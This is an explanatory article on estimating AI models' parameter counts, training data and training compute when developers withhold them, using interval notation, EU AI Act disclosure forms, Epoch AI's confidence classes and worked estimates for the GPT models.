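# Forecasting AI parameter counts, training compute and benchmark scores when developers withhold the figures

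## What AI developers withhold and why forecasts need it

People who forecast the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) work mostly from four kinds of figures: a model's parameter count, the amount of text it was trained on, the computation used to train it, and its scores on standard tests. Until about 2022, the leading developers commonly published all four in their papers. Most have since stopped publishing the first three for their largest models, and they choose which test scores to release. Forecasters projecting the next few years therefore have to work from estimates, bounds and incomplete data, and include the extra uncertainty in their forecasts.

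### The quantities and their units

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their count determines how much memory the model takes up and strongly affects how fast and how cheaply a company can run it, so forecasters use it to project hardware needs and prices. Some models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, so their active parameter count (the number used for a given piece) is smaller than their total parameter count.

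Forecasters use counts of training tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads, to estimate when developers will run short of human writing. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that put that date between 2026 and 2032 under certain assumptions.

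Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is the most useful input for a forecaster because the money, chips and electricity needed for training all scale with it. The model's ability also scales with compute, but less regularly.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores to guess when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work.

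Papers report training compute either in petaflop/s-days or as a total number of operations (FLOP). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the model's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper's appendix also derives this figure from the parameter and token counts. Each token takes two operations per parameter in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, brings the total to six. Six times 174.6 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens is again 3.14 × 10^23. The calculation ignores a component called attention, which typically accounts for under 10% of the total, according to the paper. If a developer publishes any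 two of active parameters, tokens and compute, readers can therefore estimate the third.

### The disclosure record from 2020 to 2026

Developers still routinely published such figures two years after GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how abilities appear as models grow, tabulated them for models from several developers. The first four rows below give its figures for the largest version of each model.

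| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | withheld | withheld | withheld |

LaMDA, Gopher and Chinchilla took almost the same compute, although Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla. A forecaster with only the parameter counts would have badly misjudged the scale of these runs.

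Disclosure changed in March 2023, when OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It still published benchmark scores, including 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems.

The same document shows how useful compute figures are for forecasting. OpenAI trained smaller models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4 and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c. Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token; C is compute; and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. OpenAI reports that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. A similar fit predicted the model's pass rate on most of HumanEval before training had finished, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted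 on the easiest group of problems. OpenAI rescaled compute in both plots so that GPT-4 equals 1. Readers can therefore see the shape of each curve but cannot convert its compute axis to FLOP, which they would need to do to predict what a run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies each year on what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this edition as the current one in October 2026.

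I would be wrong to read the whole fall as growing secrecy.

Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only 9 carried over unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several indicators stricter. The set of companies changed too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered for the first time and all scored in the bottom half. Only 7 companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score higher.

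Some of the decline is still real. The indicators on compute stayed largely the same, and Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs, which disclosed a training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024, disclosed no such figure in 2025. Meta, whose score dropped from 60 to 31, released no technical report for Llama 4.

By 2026, leading AI developers commonly withheld details of how they built their models. Stanford HAI reports that training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration are no longer available for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As a result, published parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, though actual counts have probably grown more. Training compute is easier to track only because outsiders can estimate it without the developer's help.

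### Who still publishes, and why others do not

In the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training run. Only IBM, Writer, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed the size of their training data. DeepSeek also disclosed its training hardware and the length of its final run, which outsiders can use to help estimate its compute.

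Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release open weights, meaning that anyone may download the parameters. Users can count the parameters but cannot tell from them how much computation the training took. Developers usually don't release the training data with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full data recipe, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

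Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is an odd exception. It tied with Midjourney for the lowest score on the index, 14, but has since volunteered the sizes of its models. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported the company's figure of 1.5 trillion parameters for Grok V9-Medium before the model's release, and The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported Musk's figure of 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7. These figures are worth recording with some caution, because a founder's post may give a single number without specifying whether it counts total or active parameters.

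Developers still publish many benchmark scores because good ones help sell a product. Wan and colleagues report that 12 of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

OpenAI said it withheld details of GPT-4 because of competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some information. Among the companies that declined to take part in the index, one told Wan and colleagues that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues suspect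 that companies also withhold information because copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and because they may see their investment in compute as a competitive advantage.

They also argue that such pressures cannot fully explain why developers withhold figures, because IBM faces the same industry conditions and satisfied every indicator on data, compute and other inputs. This argument seems right for the industry as a whole but weaker for the frontier, because a company reveals much less by publishing the details of a small model than those of its largest. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run.

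### Growth on a logarithmic scale

Brown and colleagues report that language models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, and GPT-3 then reached 175 billion. On an ordinary linear chart with a 10-centimetre bar for GPT-3, the bar for the 2018 model would be about a twentieth of a millimetre high. A logarithmic scale keeps both visible by giving equal space to equal multiplication. Each unit on a base-10 scale is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM), so the increase from 100 million to 175 billion is about 3.2 OOM.

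Growth by a constant factor makes a straight line on such a scale:

log₁₀ C(t) = α + βt

where C(t) is the quantity at time t in years, α sets the starting level and β is the growth in OOM per year. Stanford HAI gives an example in the world's total AI computing capacity, which has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. That is a β of 0.52, or a doubling every seven months. The slope also converts errors in size into errors in time. If training runs grew at this same rate, a forecaster who overestimated a model's compute by a factor of two would place it seven months too far along the trend.

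Forecasting from a fitted line of this kind assumes that the growth factor is constant over both the years in the data and the years being forecast. An ordinary least-squares fit, the usual method, also assumes that the scatter around the line is multiplicative and about equally wide throughout, so that a model at half the trend value is no more surprising than one at double. The models on the chart must also be a fair sample of the models whose growth is in question. Selective disclosure undermines this last assumption in particular, because a line through published figures includes only models whose developers chose to disclose them.

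Benchmark percentages need separate treatment, because they cannot rise above 100 and a straight line eventually will.

### Rough values, bounds, gaps and unknown models

A forecaster who builds a table of models will meet four situations, and each calls for different handling.

Sometimes the value is known roughly. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to infer GPT-4's size from the little that OpenAI had published. It estimated about 17 trillion parameters under standard scaling laws, and about 1.1 trillion if GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of the network for each token. The two estimates differ by a factor of 15, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. They are still informative, but the true size may lie outside the range between them.

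A value known only by a bound, which statisticians call censored, is firmer, though less specific. OpenAI placed GPT-4's rating on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, below the 5th percentile of human competitors. That percentile is left-censored because only its upper limit is known. On the Advanced Placement biology exam, GPT-4 earned the top mark of 5, which 15% of candidates reach, so its percentile is interval-censored between the 85th and the 100th. As a measure of ability, the same mark is right-censored because the exam has no higher score.

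Some values are missing entirely, such as the training compute of AI21 Labs' 2025 model. How a forecaster can handle a missing value depends on why it is missing. Figures are missing not at random when developers withhold them for reasons connected with the value itself, even after allowing for what else is known. If a company withholds compute for every model it makes, a forecaster who knows who made a model can't learn anything more about its size from the missing figure. But if the company publishes figures only for its small models, a missing figure is evidence that the model is big, and an average of the published figures will be too low. Wan and colleagues observe that the models with the highest estimated compute are the ones whose developers disclose least. This is consistent with figures missing not at random, but doesn't prove it while the true values stay hidden.

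Finally, some models are missing from the data entirely because nobody outside the developer knows of them, which is called truncation. A model with a censored or missing value still has a row in the table, but a truncated one does not, so the forecaster cannot count how many are absent. Grok 4.8 was truncated until someone at the company mentioned it in public. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reported in November 2026 that the model had finished pretraining but was still unreleased, and that Musk had given no scores for it. After his posts, forecasters could add a row for the model, but its values were missing. Curated datasets also omit models. Epoch AI selects models for its database of notable models by criteria such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance and citations, and Stanford HAI, which relies on that database, warns that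 it is not a census. A developer's largest model can go unrecorded for months because the developer has not announced it, so the largest model in the table is at best a lower bound on the largest in existence.

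## Recording partial knowledge as intervals

OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute but withheld GPT-4's. Forecasters can keep both models in the same table by giving every quantity a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. The two limits are almost equal for a published figure. A bound provides only one useful limit, and a missing value provides none.

### Interval notation

A square bracket means an interval includes its endpoint, and a round bracket means it doesn't. The closed interval [10^25, 10^26] FLOP contains both endpoints, the open interval (10^25, 10^26) contains neither, and the half-open interval [10^25, 10^26) contains only the lower one. Half-open intervals suit a series of adjacent bands, because a model at exactly 10^26 FLOP then belongs only to the upper band. Infinity always takes a round bracket, since no model can reach it. "At least 10^25 FLOP" becomes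 [10^25, ∞), which is right-censored, and "less than 10^25 FLOP" becomes (0, 10^25), which is left-censored.

Whether an interval includes its endpoint makes almost no numerical difference for training compute, because a run will almost never total exactly 10^25 operations. It matters more for benchmark scores, where several models can score exactly 100%, the upper limit.

Each entry needs a label for its type of interval, such as "hard bound" or "90% credible interval", because brackets alone don't show how far to trust the limits. A hard bound holds unless the statement or calculation behind it is wrong, whereas a 90% credible interval should miss the true value about one time in ten even when the forecaster has made no mistakes.

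### From a statement to an entry

The same steps work for a law, a form, a remark by a chief executive or a calculation:

1. Copy the exact wording, and note who made the statement, on what date and about which version of the model.
2. Identify the quantity. Total and active parameters are different quantities, and so are the size of a dataset and the number of tokens processed in training, or the compute of a final run and of all training stages together.
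3. Translate the wording into limits. "More than" gives an open lower limit and "at least" a closed one. A rounded figure also has limits: 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, to two significant figures, means [2.35 × 10^25, 2.45 × 10^25).
4. Choose the type. Call the limits hard only if a direct statement by the developer, an official filing or plain arithmetic would have to be wrong for the value to lie outside them. Anything else is a credible interval with a stated probability.
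5. Trace the claim to its origin and record that as the source, however many outlets have repeated it.

A figure for one stage of training is a lower limit on the total. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a small mathematics model, includes one such figure in a chart of training compute. For the rival model MiniCPM5 2B, the report could count only the trillion tokens of a middle stage, and it marks the point to show that this leaves out the earlier pretraining. For Qwen3.5, it uses the 36 trillion tokens that the developer reported for Qwen3. Arrows point towards the larger budgets that claims about the whole model family would imply, with a note that these are "not verified bounds". A forecaster copying the chart into a table should keep those qualifications.

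### Legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class when its cumulative training compute is "greater than 10^25" FLOP. If a developer confirms that a model has passed the threshold, the entry is (10^25, ∞) FLOP, a hard bound whose lower limit is open because the wording is "greater than". If the developer says the model has not passed it, the entry is (0, 10^25] FLOP.

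A model's presence in the systemic-risk class doesn't prove that its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, because the European Commission can also put a model there by its own decision. The criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include parameter count, dataset size, and compute inferred from the cost, duration or energy use of training. A developer's notification to the Commission isn't proof either. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer may have to notify before training is complete, so the run may not yet have reached the threshold.

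A model's absence from the class doesn't set an upper limit on its compute either. If a developer successfully rebuts the presumption of high-impact capabilities, its model stays out of the class even though its compute is above 10^25. The Commission can also amend the threshold, so the entry should record the figure in force on the date of the statement.

Some US state laws, including California's SB 53, set their threshold at 10^26 operations. If a developer confirmed that a finished model exceeds it, the interval for the model's training compute would be (10^26, ∞), making the European bound redundant for that model.

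### Ranges on official forms

The EU's Model Documentation Form has narrow ranges for parameter counts, but few outsiders will see them. The form is part of a chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*; Oliver and Bommasani (2025) chaired the work on that chapter. Companies that sign this voluntary code must be ready to give the EU's AI Office a total parameter count to at least two significant figures. National authorities and companies that build on the model get only one of these bands: 1–500 million, 500 million–5 billion, 5–15 billion, 15–50 billion, 50–100 billion, 100–500 billion, 500 billion–1 trillion, or more than 1 trillion. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of this.

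If a developer did publish its form with the box for 500 billion to 1 trillion ticked, the natural entry would be (5 × 10^11, 10^12] total parameters, which is only 0.3 orders of magnitude wide. The interval includes 1 trillion because the top band starts above that figure, so a model with exactly 1 trillion parameters belongs in the band below.

The compute field for national authorities is harder to convert to an interval because developers report compute "up to its order of magnitude", with 10^24 FLOP as the example. If a developer rounds down to a power of ten, 10^24 means [10^24, 10^25). If it rounds to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, it means [3.2 × 10^23, 3.2 × 10^24). A forecaster who can't tell which applies should record the range that covers both, [3.2 × 10^23, 10^25).

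Developers must publish a different form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). It has three bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. OpenAI ticked the top band in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026). The interval to record is therefore (10^13, ∞) tokens, with a hard lower bound if the unaudited filing is accurate.

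The quantity here is the size of the text dataset after pre-processing and before training, and developers may leave out datasets that keep changing. The number of tokens processed in training can be higher if the developer goes through the data several times, or lower if it uses only part of the data. Prignano and colleagues, for example, prepared a mixture of about 346 billion tokens and used 236 billion of them in the final pretraining run. Multiplying Astra's 10 trillion by six and by a parameter count therefore would not give a strict lower limit on its compute.

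The top band also groups very different models together. Maynard compared 11 entries from these summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Six were in the top band and five in the middle one. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5 shared the top band with SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, so the filings can't be used to rank these models by dataset size.

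Some developers add a figure to the band they report, which can narrow the interval considerably. According to Maynard, the image-model developer Bria reported the middle band on a form and added "up to 19.2 billion tokens". The band gives [10^9, 10^13] and the added figure gives (0, 1.92 × 10^10]. Both are hard bounds on the same quantity, so the forecaster can keep only their overlap, [10^9, 1.92 × 10^10], which reduces the width from 4 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

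A missing summary gives no interval. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models for which the lab believed a summary was mandatory but could not find one. The right entry for the model's dataset size is a missing value, not the lowest band.

### Ratios stated by developers

Developers sometimes give a ratio instead of an absolute figure, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-4's compute with that of its small test models. A forecaster can convert the ratio to an absolute figure only if the size of one of the models is known or can be estimated.

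Suppose a developer announces that its new model took "ten times the compute of the previous model". Outsiders estimate that the previous model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, [6.7 × 10^24, 6 × 10^25]. If the ratio is exactly ten, the new model's interval is [6.7 × 10^25, 6 × 10^26]. This is still a 90% interval, because knowing the exact ratio doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the previous model's compute.

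The forecaster should also record the ratio in its own row. If the estimate for the old model is too high by a factor of two, so is the estimate for the new one, and the growth between them is still tenfold. Two separate rows with wide intervals would lose that information, and forecasters often care most about growth.

The wording of a claim such as "ten times the compute of the previous model" needs checking before the claim is recorded as an interval. "Ten times the compute" could refer to the final training run, the whole research programme or the size of the cluster. It could also mean effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra hardware. "The previous model" might be the last release or the last major version.

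### Physical limits

A chip can't perform more operations than its peak speed allows, so the amount of chip-time used for training puts a ceiling on compute. A worked example in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, concerns ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. The V100's peak speed is 125 × 10^12 operations a second for 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. The maximum is

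2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for memory and for one another. Epoch AI assumes a utilization (the share of the peak that the run achieves) of 30% for this model and gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The ceiling doesn't depend on that assumption, but the number of chip-days used to calculate it is only approximate ("roughly"). If the true figure could be as high as 2,750 chip-days, the ceiling should be 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP. Outsiders can calculate looser ceilings of the same kind from the capacity of a developer's data centres.

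The four examples give these entries:

| Evidence | Quantity | Interval | Type | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed above EU threshold (invented) | Training compute | (10^25, ∞) FLOP | Hard | Developer's statement | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra filing | Text dataset | (10^13, ∞) tokens | Hard | OpenAI | 2 September 2026 |
| "Ten times the previous model" (invented) | Training compute | [6.7 × 10^25, 6 × 10^26] FLOP | 90% | Developer's ratio and an outside estimate | May 2026 |
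| ImageGPT chip-time | Training compute | (0, 3.0 × 10^22] FLOP | Hard | OpenAI's chip-days, from Epoch AI | 2020 |

### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Many forecasters will start from Epoch AI's database, where each record has one of three confidence labels. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these labels have been defined as 90% intervals since 19 June 2024. The last column of the table below divides each interval's half-width by 1.645, which gives the standard deviation if errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's definition does not include that assumption.

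| Class | 90% interval, either way | Half-width (OOM) | Standard deviation (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Likely | 10 times | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 1.5 | 0.91 |

Epoch AI assigns the class based on what it had to assume. A value the developer reported directly is Confident. So is an estimate where only the utilization is unknown, since utilization for language models typically ranges only from 30% to 50%. MedBERT, a medical language model, illustrates the kind of gap that can move an estimate to Likely. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's faster tensor cores. These missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

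The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is rated Speculative because Epoch AI had to infer rough values for the hardware and the length of the run from secondhand reporting. The interval runs from 1/31 of the central estimate to 31 times it, a nearly thousandfold range. If training compute grew 3.3 times a year, an error at the edge of this interval would misplace GPT-4 by almost three years on the trend.

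The labels are coarse in two ways. Each record has one label for compute, parameters and dataset size, set by the most uncertain of the three, so an open-weights model can be labelled Speculative because of its compute even though anyone can count its parameters exactly. A factor of three is also far too wide for a figure like GPT-3's training compute, which OpenAI published to three significant figures. Where a record's notes show how Epoch AI got the value, a forecaster can do better by building a separate interval for each quantity.

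### Multiplying uncertain factors

Estimates of compute usually come from multiplying several uncertain numbers. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, which makes the errors easier to combine. Take an invented run on chips with a peak speed of exactly 10^15 operations a second, and suppose that these are the 90% intervals for everything else:

| Factor | 90% interval | Central value | Half-width (OOM) |
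|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 to 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.30 |
| Days of training | 60 to 135 | 90 | 0.18 |
| Utilization | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Each central value is the geometric mean of its limits, which is the midpoint between them on a logarithmic scale. The product of the central values, the peak speed and 86,400 seconds a day is 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The simplest way to get limits is to multiply the low values together, then the high ones, which amounts to adding the half-widths. They sum to 0.59, a factor of 3.9 either way, so the range is [1.6 × 10^25, 2.3 × 10^26]. The run would reach the bottom of this range only with few chips, a short schedule and poor utilization all at once. If the three errors are independent, that combination is unlikely, and the range holds the true value about 99% of the time, which makes it too wide to call a 90% interval.

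For independent errors, variances add. Since every half-width here is the same multiple of its standard deviation, the half-widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

h = √(0.30² + 0.18² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.37

This is a factor of 2.3 either way, or [2.6 × 10^25, 1.4 × 10^26]. Most of that width comes from the largest error, the one in the chip count, so a better count would narrow the interval, but halving the uncertainty about utilization would hardly change it. Uncertainty about the invented ratio above also adds little. If "ten times" could mean anything from 7 to 14, the new model's interval widens only from a factor of 3 to about 3.2.

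Independence is often doubtful. If the chip count and the number of days come from the same leak, a leaker who exaggerated one may well have exaggerated the other. For two errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂.

A correlation of 0.5 between chips and days raises the factor in the example from 2.3 to 2.7. If all three inputs were perfectly positively correlated, adding the half-widths would be correct. Correlation can also be negative. If the forecaster has a good figure for total chip-time, overestimating the chips means underestimating the days, and the two errors largely cancel. Using the chip-time directly is then better.

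If every factor has hard limits, the product of the lows is the hard lower limit of the result, and the product of the highs is its hard upper limit. Combining variances instead would wrongly exclude possible values. If one factor has no upper limit, neither does the product.

### Common errors

The arithmetic midpoint of the band from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens is about 5 trillion, and the geometric midpoint is 100 billion. They differ by a factor of 50, and the form gives no reason to prefer either to any other value in the band. The top band has no upper limit, so it has no midpoint. A forecaster who entered 10 trillion for every model in it would find no growth in dataset size from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, simply because of the substitution. Statistical methods for censored data can use the interval directly.

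Midpoints are easier to defend for dates. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* replaces an unknown day with the 15th of the month, and an unknown month and day with 1 July. The first substitution is harmless, but the second can be off by six months, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in compute at growth of 3.3 times a year.

The FAQ for Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x", which sounds like a guarantee, but a 90% interval leaves a 10% chance that the true value lies outside it. With twenty models and independent errors, the chance that all twenty true values lie inside their 90% intervals is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A method that treats the limits as hard bounds will probably have to distort the trend to fit at least one interval that doesn't contain the true value. Two 90% intervals for the same model may also fail to overlap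 even if neither forecaster made a mistake.

A forecaster should record an anonymous claim that a model has "at least 2 trillion parameters" as a wide credible interval around 2 trillion, with some probability below that figure, rather than as the hard limit [2 × 10^12, ∞). The source may be wrong, out of date or talking about another model.

Several articles that repeat one source count as a single piece of evidence. Suppose that five articles give the same figure for a model, and that the 90% interval for one report alone is a factor of ten. If the reports were independent, we could divide the interval's half-width on a log scale by √5, which would narrow it to a factor of 2.8. If all five go back to one social media post, the interval is still a factor of ten. Treating them as independent would turn a Likely estimate into a Confident one without any new information. Articles that give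 the same unusual figure or cite each other usually share an origin.

When only some of a model's parameters are active at a time, both Epoch AI and Prignano and colleagues use the active parameters to estimate training compute. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Inkling, an open-weights model that Thinking Machines Lab released in 2026, has 975 billion total parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Six times 41 billion times 45 trillion is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Using total parameters instead gives 2.6 × 10^26, which is 24 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the 10^26 threshold. The bands on the EU's Model Documentation Form are for total parameters, so a forecaster can't put them directly into this formula.

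## Estimating training compute from outside the developer

When a developer withholds a model's training compute, outsiders can estimate it from the chips and time its training run took, from the model's size and the number of tokens it processed, from its benchmark scores, or from the computing power its developer could afford.

| Method | Inputs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × time × peak speed × utilization | Hardware, length of run, number format | Factor of 1.3 if only utilization is unknown; 2 to 30 if chips and days are guesses too |
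| 6 × active parameters × tokens | Model size, tokens processed | About 10% if the developer published both; otherwise the combined error of the guesses |
| Curve fitted to benchmark scores | Scores, and other models with known compute | Factor of 2.2 on average, sometimes 5 or more |
| Ceiling from capacity or spending | Power, chip counts or cloud bills | Upper limit only; often 10 to 100 times too high |

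Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute from parameter and token counts when it can, because estimates from hardware usually require a guess at utilization. For closed models, however, the evidence about hardware is sometimes better.

### Chips, time and number format

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = n × t × p × u

where n is the number of chips, t the length of the run in seconds, p the peak speed of one chip and u the utilization.

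GPT-4 is a convenient case. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 312 × 10^12 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed the run would have come to

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

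At 30% to 50% utilization, GPT-4's training hardware would have performed between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, which corresponds to 33% utilization. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates rest on secondhand reports, possibly the same ones.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, the A100's successor, performs 1,979 × 10^12 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and half as many in 16-bit. A forecaster who knows the chips and the training time but not the format can therefore be wrong by a factor of two. If the developer used 8-bit arithmetic for only part of the training, the correct figure lies between the 8-bit and 16-bit estimates.

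Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, even though it is less precise, so an 8-bit run gets the larger total. The parameter-and-token formula doesn't depend on the number format. When that formula gives twice the hardware estimate, a wrong guess about the format is one of the first things to check.

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI had more evidence about the cluster than about the total number of operations. It used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Both ranges are 80% intervals, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Epoch AI used them to estimate the run's cost, but they can also be used to estimate its compute. With 16-bit arithmetic and utilization of 30% to 50%, the central values give about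 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the errors are independent, the 80% interval is roughly 1.4 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, the central estimate and both ends of this interval double.

### GPT-5 from parameters and tokens

OpenAI has published neither the active parameters of GPT-5 nor the tokens it processed. Suppose that it has 10^11 active parameters, a number outsiders have to infer from its price and speed, and that pretraining covered 3 × 10^13 tokens. Then

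6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

slightly less than the estimate for GPT-4.

The uncertainty in the compute estimate comes from its inputs. If the parameter count is known to within a factor of three and the token count to within a factor of two, both as 90% intervals, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3.7, or between 4.9 × 10^24 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 covers only pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. The total also includes post-training, in which the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the two models' totals without giving either in FLOP, but it reports that until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. At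 that ratio, GPT-5's total would still round to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For OpenAI's o-series, the reasoning models that came before GPT-5, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. At 30%, GPT-5's total would be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and if post-training took as much compute as pretraining, it would be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

All of these totals fit Epoch AI's broader observation that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That limit is 6.3 × 10^25, based on 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

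### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times the compute of the one before, so a drop in compute needs explaining. Epoch AI's explanation starts with post-training. It estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

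That explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and do better still. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had too little time. Post-training at a larger scale needs many experiments, which cost more on a larger model, and specially made training problems, which take months to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI doubts how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

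Most of this is reasoning about incentives, and Epoch AI concedes that the tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. Still, the ranking of GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 in training compute doesn't depend on the exact saving. The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 14 times the pretraining estimate for GPT-5. Even if post-training doubled GPT-5's total, the top of its interval, 1.3 × 10^26, would fall just short of the bottom of GPT-4.5's. I would trust the ranking more than either estimate.

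The ranking applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### How reinforcement learning changes the total

Much of the new post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The factor of six no longer fits, because the model also generates the text it is trained on. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six more, but the developer may discard many attempts without training on them.

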